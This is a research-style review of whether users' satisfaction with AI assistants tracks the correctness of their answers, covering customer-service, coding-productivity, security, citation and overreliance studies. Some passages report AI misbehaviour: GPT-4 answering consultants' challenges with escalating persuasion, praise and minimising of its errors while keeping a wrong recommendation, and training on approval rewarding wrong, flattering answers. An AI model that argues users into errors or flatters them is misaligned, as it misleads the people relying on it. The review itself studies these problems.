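*LLM-Rubric* (2025) reports a similar result for conversations with AI assistants. The correlation between people's overall satisfaction and an automated estimate of the share of factually correct sentences was at most about 0.2. The estimate contains errors, so the true correlation could be higher here too.

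### Customer-service conversations with a known outcome

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study by three Amazon researchers, found a weak relationship between satisfaction and correctness in customer service. A faulty measure of correctness is a much less plausible explanation here. The study tested AI agents that handle requests to a shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. At the end of each conversation, software checked whether the agent had made the right changes in the company's database, such as refunding the right order. For some of the shop's tasks, a language model also checked what the agent had told the customer.

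Three people then read 150 of the transcripts without knowing the outcomes and rated how satisfying each conversation was, from 1 to 7. They gave 40 conversations a score of 5 or more, but the agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%).

The failure rate among the satisfying conversations was 57.5%, almost the same as the 57.3% in the whole sample, so picking them out was no better than picking at random. The correlation between satisfaction and success was -0.147, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of 150. The readers' scores for perceived helpfulness were no better as a guide. Random variation between readers doesn't explain this, because the three agreed closely with one another.

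Bodhwani and colleagues also made one agent worse on purpose, for instance by cutting off its output. The highest-rated of these versions scored 4.6 out of 7 for a conversation that ended before the task was complete.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the readers were not the customers. The study of recipe and home-repair assistants showed that outside readers can judge a conversation very differently from the person who had it. A real customer would also find out later whether the refund had arrived, so a rating given a week afterwards might reflect success much more closely than one given at the end of the chat.

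A language model judged conversations more accurately when it had more information. Bodhwani and colleagues gave it a larger set of conversations, in which 40.2% of tasks had failed. When the model had only the conversation and rated it as a customer would, 32.7% of the conversations it rated as satisfying were failures. When it also had the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and had to assess whether the agent had solved the problem, the figure fell to 20.0%. The researchers attribute the improvement to the extra evidence, but asking whether the problem was solved instead of how the conversation felt may also have helped. An organisation could make both changes in its own surveys.

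The study also covered mathematics tutoring, where 12 of the 31 sessions that people rated 8 out of 10 or higher ended with a wrong answer. Without the failure rate for all the tutoring sessions, we can't tell whether highly rated sessions were more likely to end with a correct answer.

### Where opinions do follow correctness

People's opinions follow correctness more closely in some other studies, though these measured something slightly different from satisfaction. *But it sounded confident* gave people accurate and inaccurate AI advice about medical symptoms. Accuracy affected their trust more than anything else the study examined, including whether the advice sounded confident. Participants often but not always recognised inaccurate advice. The stronger relationship is unsurprising, because trust is closer to a judgment of accuracy than satisfaction is.

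The evidence conflicts even on trust. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites MIT research in which patients often trusted AI recommendations more than human clinicians' recommendations, even when the AI was wrong. The results probably differ because some errors are much easier to spot than others, so each study's result depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

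The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a 2024 study by Armbruster and colleagues in which physicians considered a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful and gave those answers lower scores for usefulness or correctness. But the same physicians judged both harm and quality, so an answer whose danger they missed would have looked fine on both measures. The agreement between their judgments therefore doesn't show that the scores followed an independent standard of correctness.

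The best case for user feedback comes from users' written complaints. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to an AI's reply. They asked two language models to improve each reply, once with the user's objection and once without it.

When given the user's objection, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% of cases with the objection and 26% without. Users had therefore noticed real faults that the models often missed without the objection.

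These gains are less certain than they look, because another language model labeled each problem as fixed or not, and its labels for the real conversations agreed only modestly with a human check. Many complaints were also matters of taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first used a model to discard any complaint that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and only 48% remained.

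Since complaints cover only visible errors, they are more useful for repairing an assistant than for estimating how often it is wrong.

### The missing comparison from real workplaces

No organisation appears to have published a study in which experts checked a sample of the answers that employees rated when using an everyday workplace assistant. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (2024) lists feedback buttons among the common ways of evaluating assistants and warns of their limitations, but it does not measure the correlation between ratings and correctness.

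Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States have come fairly close to such a comparison. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from scientists who use the laboratory's supercomputers. The researchers built a system that uses the assistant's logs to diagnose why an answer failed, for example because the documentation lacked the information or the assistant didn't retrieve it. They ran the system on 2,174 replies, and three experts supplied reference judgments for 150 of them. After the researchers revised the system, its diagnoses matched the experts' on 123 of the 150, up from 108.

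This evaluation compares an automated diagnosis with expert opinion and does not consider users' satisfaction. But it already includes the part of a satisfaction and correctness study that takes the most work, because experts have examined real replies and could give a verdict of "no failure". Comparing their verdicts with users' ratings of the same replies would take little extra work. Jiang and colleagues also found that a support ticket's "complete" flag did not reliably mean that anyone had solved the problem, which is a reason to distrust the completion rates that help desks often report.

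Until an organisation publishes such a comparison, the evidence comes from people in other settings:

| Study | Who rated what | Yardstick for correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Shitrit and colleagues | Five hospital doctors, answers to 50 real dilemmas | Whether citations existed and were relevant | Weak and inconsistent correlations for AI answers |
| Nahar and colleagues | 599 US adults, 18 replies each | Answers written to be correct or wrong | Correct answers 0.75 points above hallucinations; refusals far below both |
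| Wang and colleagues | Search users, 554 summaries in a laboratory and 1,318 from a commercial search engine | Automated quality scores | Correlations of 0.01 to 0.32 |
| *LLM-Rubric* | Human judges, conversations with AI assistants | Automated estimate of the share of correct sentences | Correlation no better than about 0.2 |
| Bodhwani and colleagues | Three readers, 150 customer-service transcripts | Mainly the final state of the company's database | Correlation of -0.147, hard to distinguish from zero |
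| *But it sounded confident* | People reading advice about symptoms | Advice that was accurate or inaccurate | Inaccurate advice significantly reduced trust |

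## How programmers misjudge what the tool did for them

Researchers can time a programmer's work and run the finished code against tests. This makes programming easier to study than office work, where most evaluators had only civil servants' estimates of the time they saved. In the best-known trial, experienced developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

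That slowdown happened with the tools of early 2025 and has probably reversed since. The developers' mistake still matters because organisations continue to ask staff how much time AI saves them.

### A trial with 16 experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial with tools from February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help write.

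Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. This kept developers from saving AI for the tasks that suited it, and buyers can use the same method. Developers could use AI on 136 of the 246 tasks, with any tool they chose or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

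The developers logged how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time overall.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results work out like this:

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
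| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Logged times | 119 |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial only narrowly rules out no effect. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is stronger. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, developers who believed the tool had cut their time by 20% were wrong by 22 percentage points.

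Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the method of averaging across tasks. By chance, the AI group had slightly harder tasks, and without a correction for this the figure rises to 34%.

The developers could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the logged times on tasks that allowed AI and 0.59 on the others. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, and their own logs contained the evidence against their belief.

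Programmers have trouble judging how much AI helped them partly because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Lijo calculates that, for the same reason, the trial's data can only show that AI helped on somewhere between 3% and 82% of the tasks. Each developer also had only about 15 tasks to judge from.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were also large and complex, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had unwritten conventions that the AI had no information about. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

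The fifth explanation is over-optimism. The developers could have worked without AI on any task, but they expected it to help and presumably kept using it when it didn't. If so, this mistaken belief partly caused the slowdown. Becker and colleagues treat all five explanations as suggestive because the trial was too small to test them separately.

Inexperience with the tools may not explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. In a reply that Willison reproduces on a weblog, one of the researchers accepts that some skills may appear only after hundreds of hours, which the study could not test. The researcher adds that developers with that much practice might become worse at working without AI. A trial would then show a bigger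 benefit from AI even if it helped them no more than before.

### What later studies found

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

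METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the developers and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

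METR's view that the true benefit is larger relies partly on developers' expectations of AI, and the first trial showed how wrong those can be. Still, when developers turn down paid work to avoid coding without AI, that is stronger evidence than a survey answer. The slowdown is best treated as dated. It is unclear how much of the change comes from better models, because none of the studies reviewed in *Vibe Coding* (2026) varied the model while holding developer experience and task difficulty constant.

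Researchers have not clearly remeasured the gap between programmers' beliefs and their performance. In May, METR (2026) knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people using the same measure.

In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The two can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard nobody much needed. METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff, who knew about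 the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Programmers can also underestimate how much a tool helped them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which developers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster with the tool but estimated the gain at about 35%. An organisation therefore can't correct its survey by subtracting 40 points from every answer.

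*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants. In the papers that explicitly studied productivity, 71% of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. The comparison is exploratory and mixes different tasks and tools, so misjudgment may explain only part of the difference. The wording of the questions may also contribute. A developer who disagrees that "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that the tool got in the way, and the response doesn't show which.

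### Whether programmers prefer the tools that help them most

Programmers who misjudge how much time a tool saves might still be able to tell which of two tools is better, and that is what a buyer comparing products needs to know. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The RealHumanEval* with 243 programmers, about 80% of them students. Each spent 35 minutes on short coding tasks, either without AI or with one of seven models. A task counted as complete only when the code passed hidden tests, so the times below are for correct solutions.

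The models are now old, but the comparison is still useful. CodeLlama is a family of models from Meta, and the number after the name is the model's size.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 5.09 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 4.19 |

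GPT-3.5 ranked first on every measure, so the programmers' preferences were of some use. But they rated CodeLlama-34b the least helpful of the three models, even though people using it finished tasks over a minute faster than people using CodeLlama-7b. They also accepted fewer of its suggestions, although the difference from CodeLlama-7b could be due to chance.

The programmers' comments suggest why. Some complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions were irrelevant to their code or in the wrong programming language. Its chat version also took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the chat versions of the other two models. These problems annoyed people but didn't slow them down much overall.

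Programmers also rated chat assistants as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with either.

Mozannar and colleagues found that the programmers' behaviour was a better guide to performance. They checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the task times. An organisation that already logs how many suggestions its programmers accept could also log how many they keep.

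### Code that works but isn't secure

Tests quickly show a programmer whether code runs, but a security flaw can stay hidden until someone exploits it. We therefore expect programmers to be worse at judging whether their code is secure than whether it works.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, tasks such as encrypting text and blocking access to files outside a particular folder. The researchers gave 33 of them, chosen at random, access to an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than the others on four of the five tasks the researchers analysed, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

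Later studies support only part of this. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build the login and link-management features of a web application with either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Security did not differ significantly between the three groups, though the study was not large enough to detect small differences reliably. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

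Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, asked 44 professional developers to do one task with GitHub Copilot and a different one without it. On the harder task, which involved getting permission to read a user's Gmail inbox, 20 of the 22 developers who used Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 who didn't. Those who used Copilot took 23 minutes on average, compared with 62 minutes for the others.

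None of the code was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the other task, for example, no developer's program checked that the server's security certificate matched the server it was connecting to. The researchers had told every developer that they would assess the code's security. Even so, developers had 88 chances to say that they had not solved a task securely and did so only 11 times.

Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on this confidence. The evidence for Perry and colleagues' finding that AI makes people overconfident is therefore weaker than the evidence that developers are overconfident about security with or without it. "Fully secure" was also a strict standard, and some developers may have meant only that their code was secure enough for an exercise.

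The Gmail task shows how a satisfaction survey could miss security flaws. Copilot doubled the number of developers with working code and cut the time by more than half. The developers could see both improvements and had good reason to rate it highly, but most did not recognise the security flaws that remained.

### Why less effort can feel like less time

Becker and colleagues examined screen recordings of 74 tasks from METR's first trial and found that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and they were idle slightly more often.

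Waiting for an answer is easier than working one out, and some of the developers said that AI made the work take less effort. If people judge how long a task took partly by how hard they had to think, two easy hours may seem shorter than an hour and a half of hard work. This would explain why developers logged longer times but still believed they had been faster. The trial did not test this explanation, and Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence that developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

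A survey at the bank BNY Mellon also suggests that people value AI assistants for more than speed. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of the engineers who responded were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, while around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was 0.34, so time saved accounted for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. In interviews, engineers said they no longer had to interrupt colleagues or search through websites for help. Making work less tiring is a benefit and may be worth paying for, but an organisation that counts it as hours saved will overestimate how much more work its staff can do.

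Checking the AI's output takes effort, and skipping the check saves time. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 software engineers, found that AI assistants shifted engineers' thinking about security from when they write code to when they review it. An engineer who reviews quickly may then hardly think about security.

Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst would score higher in a survey of time saved, even though their brief still contains both errors.

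Lijo calculates a break-even point to compare the time a tool saves with the time lost to its errors. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets three extra errors through in every 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so it is worth using only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with later. Staff can guess at the time saved but can't report errors they missed.

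## How wrong answers get past the user

The manager who gave the contract summary a thumbs-up saw a 30-day notice period and had nothing to compare it with. Thirty days and 90 days are both ordinary notice periods, so neither would have looked wrong. Finding the right clause in the contract might take five minutes, but checking every statement in the summary could take an hour, and by then the manager might as well have read the contract. The mistake does no harm until someone tries to give notice, perhaps two years later. By then the manager may have changed jobs, and nobody will think to correct the rating.

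Omissions are even harder to notice, because there is no wrong statement to question. Axios' May 2026 article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study of first-year medical students who used AI drafts to revise their own clinical notes. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long the symptoms had lasted, yet two-thirds of the students found them helpful as a first draft. The quality of the students' notes generally held up, perhaps because they had already written a version and could see what the draft lacked, a comparison that someone who starts from the AI's draft can't make.

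### Visible and hidden errors

Let e be an assistant's error rate and d the share of its errors that users notice (the detection rate). Visible errors then make up e × d of all answers, and hidden errors, the ones users miss, make up e × (1 - d).

Suppose tool A gets 10% of its answers wrong and its users catch 60% of the errors. In 100 answers, they catch six errors and miss four. Tool B gets 20% wrong and its users catch only 20% of the errors, so in 100 answers they catch four and miss 16. B makes twice as many errors as A and leaves four times as many in people's work, but its users have fewer to complain about. They would still have fewer to complain about than A's users if they caught any share of B's errors below 30%.

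Users also complain about correct answers. An accountant who remembers last year's tax rate may reject this year's. If users wrongly flag a share f of the correct answers, the complaint rate rises by (1 - e) × f. The table assumes that f is 5% for both tools and that users report every error they notice.

| Per 100 answers | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 6 | 4 |
| Hidden errors | 4 | 16 |
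| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 4.5 | 4 |
| Total complaints | 10.5 | 8 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 4.5% | 17% |

As with the survey question about Copilot's false statements, a manager can't work back from the total to the error rate. (An organisation can estimate d by planting known errors in outputs, which a later section explains.)

The number of visible errors probably also affects how much people use a tool. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes a 2026 experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, in which 577 people used an AI system set to make errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it generated. People relied on it less when they observed more errors. That reaction should work well for diagrams, where mistakes are often easy to see. But B's users see fewer errors than A's, so the same reaction would lead them to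 rely more on their tool, even though it is the worse one.

### What a check costs

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds any error, while a missed error takes two hours to fix. If 10% of answers are wrong, skipping the check loses an average of 12 minutes per answer, so checking saves time. If only 2% are wrong, skipping it loses an average of 2.4 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so a user can reasonably stop checking.

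Users have less reason to check an answer if a colleague will have to spend the two hours fixing any mistake. Five minutes of checking then saves the user no time, however often the assistant is wrong. According to a March 2026 paper cited by Axios, service workers who didn't validate AI-generated content skipped it mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

A more accurate tool can therefore leave just as many hidden errors. If A's error rate fell to 4%, and its users stopped checking in response and noticed no errors, there would still be four hidden errors in every 100 answers. The six visible errors would disappear, along with the complaints about them. This is an extreme case, because real users would spot some errors without trying, but an organisation that sees complaints fall after an upgrade should find out whether people are still checking.

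Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what people do when they miss an AI assistant's errors. They planted believable mistakes in the replies of an assistant built on GPT-4 and asked 77 people recruited from two universities to use it to take a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. A browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, copying and typing. People who let more of the planted mistakes into their work tended to start without reading the task carefully, copy whole sections of the assistant's text and edit little of it.

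These are correlations, and copying may be a sign of haste or lack of interest rather than a cause of missed errors. The researchers also set the time limits so that people would need the assistant to finish, which left them less time to check its answers than they would have in less hurried work, though many jobs have similar deadlines.

Some of the people who missed errors had hesitated and asked the assistant a follow-up question, then accepted the false information anyway. Their errors are hard to classify as visible or hidden, because they suspected something but their finished work contained the same mistake as the work of people who had suspected nothing.

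Taking longer over an answer may not help either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims, sometimes with help from an AI explanation or passages from other sources. The correlation between time spent and accuracy was only 0.099. When people with this help judged a claim wrongly, their confidence still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People without it mostly guessed and had low confidence.

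### Convincing reasons for a wrong answer

An assistant usually gives reasons with its answer, and plausible reasons can make checking seem unnecessary. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment with 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) is the firm's own account of the experiment, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues) is the academic version.

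Some of the consultants worked on a case about Kleding, a fictitious company with three clothing brands. They had to recommend one brand for investment, using a financial spreadsheet and notes from interviews with executives. The case had a right answer, and the researchers had made it hard enough that GPT-4's first attempt would be wrong. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews.

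Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4. A third group used GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training, which included an example of the model failing at reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily for this kind of problem. Only 60% of that group chose the right brand.

Many participants told the researchers informally that they found GPT-4's rationale very convincing. They had good reason to be careful, because their results counted towards their performance reviews and bonuses. Candelon and colleagues suggest that the training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. That explanation is a guess, but the result is a concern for any organisation that relies mainly on a short course and a warning to protect against errors.

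The experiment gives a rough idea of how often consultants caught GPT-4's error on one hard problem. It can't show how often AI misleads them in ordinary work, because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would fail. Almost everyone with access to GPT-4 used it, and its first answer was wrong, so about 70% of the untrained group must have caught the error or worked around it. But most of them would have been right without the tool. The net loss was 14 correct answers per 100 consultants in the untrained group and about 25 in the trained one.

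Other consultants had to invent a new shoe and plan its launch, a task the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. Graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the work done with GPT-4 about 32% higher in quality. Consultants were right to trust the model's fluent output on this task, but those working on Kleding saw no obvious sign in the output that their task was different.

The model that produced these results is now outdated. Current models would probably solve the Kleding case, but users still have to decide whether to believe a well-argued answer on the problems those models get wrong.

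### Challenging the assistant

A user who suspects an error may just ask the assistant whether it is sure. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4's answers while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend. This was apparently the Kleding case again. The researchers classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies across conversations containing 4,339 prompts.

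When consultants first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 defended it with more statistics and detail. If they persisted, it apologised, praised them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of tactics, such as conspicuous calculations and references to what "we" had found. It sometimes admitted a mistake but called it minor. After several rounds of questioning, a consultant could therefore have a longer and more impressive case for the same wrong answer.

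Downes, a commentator on education and technology, objects that the researchers tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that their business case may not have a correct answer, in which case a model that defends one reasonable view against another is doing nothing wrong. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker if this was the Kleding case, because about 85% of the consultants who worked on that case without AI reached the answer the researchers had set as correct.

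More importantly, a list of tactics doesn't establish how often they worked. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 are those who tried to validate the output, most of the consultants never challenged GPT-4, so its skill at answering objections made no difference to them.

Chatbots also back down when challenged. Axios describes the familiar reply in which a chatbot admits it was wrong, then makes another error. Liu and colleagues list mistaken backtracking under challenge among the known problems of these systems. If a model sometimes defends wrong answers and sometimes abandons correct ones, its response to a challenge is weak evidence of whether the original answer was right. Walsh recommends that users check facts outside the chat, and that organisations run a second AI system solely to criticise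 the first one's output.

### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

Citations are supposed to make checking easier, but they only help a user who reads the source.

For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote just over 200 legal questions and put them to three research tools sold to American lawyers. The tools retrieve legal documents and use them to write an answer. LexisNexis had advertised its tool's linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". The researchers checked whether each answer was correct and whether the cited sources supported it. They called an answer "misgrounded" if its key claims cited a source that didn't support them. For example, American courts recognise a right to same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for it is misgrounded, because that case is about police questioning.

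Magesh and colleagues counted both false statements and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and found them in 17% to 33% of each tool's answers. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, was the best of the three and answered 65% of the questions accurately. Its advertising was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

Lexis+ AI gave one wrong answer that a quick check would miss. Asked about abortion law, it applied a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which was real and which no court had overturned. LexisNexis displayed a symbol beside the citation marking it as good law. A lawyer could confirm that the case existed, the link worked and the decision still stood without noticing the error. To find it, the lawyer would have to read the decision and know that *Casey*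 had been overruled.

Magesh and colleagues therefore consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. This inference is reasonable, but they measured how often the tools were wrong, not how often lawyers noticed. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without access to legal documents, so retrieval lowered the error rate, but it may also have made lawyers less likely to notice the remaining errors. The figures date from the first half of 2024, and the companies have since changed their products. This report discusses newer legal benchmarks alongside other tests against known answers.

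Ordinary users don't seem to look closely at what a citation supports. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and chose the better one. Answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 of the conversations, a language model also read the cited pages and judged whether they supported the claims. Irrelevant citations were linked to winning votes almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so there was no clear sign that users penalized them.

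Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Systems that retrieve more web pages tend to cite more of them, and their answers may be better for reasons unrelated to the citations. That could explain why citations in general are associated with winning, but it explains less well why the association is almost as strong for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones.

### Length and confident wording

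Longer answers also won more votes in the Search Arena data, with a coefficient of 0.334. If the researchers scaled length in the usual way, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 58% of the time, other things being equal. The coefficient was less than half as large when people were looking up a single fact, presumably because they could see that they didn't need a long answer.

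Longer answers may also have better content, and votes can't show whether they do. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated length from content in an experiment, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam questions or trivia and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants didn't know the subjects, so they had to judge from the model's explanation.

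People who read the models' normal explanations were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, they rated the correct one as more likely to be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, ranked the correct answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

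The researchers then varied the explanations and found that longer ones made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording also strongly affected confidence, which was lowest when the explanation began with "I am not sure" and highest when it began with "I am sure", whichever model had written it.

That responsiveness could be useful if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where it did, people got better at judging which answers were correct. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because people who suspected an error still didn't know the right answer. When participants in the exam-question experiments overruled the model, they were correct 33% of the time, while the model had been correct on 39% of those same questions.

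The models are old, but the finding about readers may still hold. It seems to conflict with *But it sounded confident*, where accuracy affected trust in medical advice more than a confident tone did. The most likely explanation is that most people know something about common symptoms and can judge the advice itself. People often ask a question because they don't know the subject, and tone and length should influence them most in those cases.

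### When experts and source-checking help

Experts do notice errors in their own subjects. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists evaluated AI answers to questions about academic papers. All ten mentioned some kind of incorrect answer before the researchers gave them a list of possible faults. They may also have missed errors, so this result doesn't show what share of errors experts catch, and evaluating answers was their whole task. The researchers also found that unnecessary background in some answers obscured the main error and made it harder to verify.

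The most detailed recent evidence comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe CORA, an assistant they built to answer clinical questions and cite guidelines, textbooks and case reports. In the study with doctors, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model that was not among the strongest of 2026. Each of the 46 doctors answered 16 questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether each citation supported it. They could then change their own answer before moving on.

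Overall, the assistant helped these doctors substantially. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 improved while only one got worse.

Reading the citations was informative. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. The trouble came in the cases where CORA was wrong and the citations seemed to back it up:

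| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the correct answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the correct answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Doctors who read the sources and found no support for a wrong answer almost always resisted it, while those who thought a source supported it usually gave up their own correct answer. The second row covers only 48 decisions, but the gap is too large to put down to chance. The influence may run partly the other way, since doctors who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support in the sources.

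The table also shows that in 61 of 171 cases, a doctor who was wrong saw the right answer from CORA and didn't adopt it. Doctors abandoned a correct answer when CORA was wrong only 17 times. Unwarranted doubt was the more common mistake for these doctors, and training them only to be more suspicious might have made them less accurate.

Based on the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, the doctors had the correct answer 48 times before they saw CORA's answer and 31 times after. They were specialists who had just been asked to examine the sources, so office staff who skim a summary will probably do worse.

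The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, so any disagreement was obvious. But people at work usually ask the assistant first, because doing the task themselves beforehand would use up the time they hoped to save.

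## What training on approval does to accuracy

Before an AI assistant reaches an office, its developer has usually trained it on the choices of people who read its answers and picked the ones they preferred. Like workplace users, these people can miss errors, and when they do, the training can reward wrong answers.

Experiments with small models show that training on approval can reduce accuracy. The evidence on current commercial models is more mixed, because developers also train on correctness and have started to work against flattery directly. Very little is publicly known about how sellers of workplace products use their customers' ratings.

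### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can already write fluent answers. The model writes two answers to the same request, a person picks the better one, and the developers collect many thousands of these choices.

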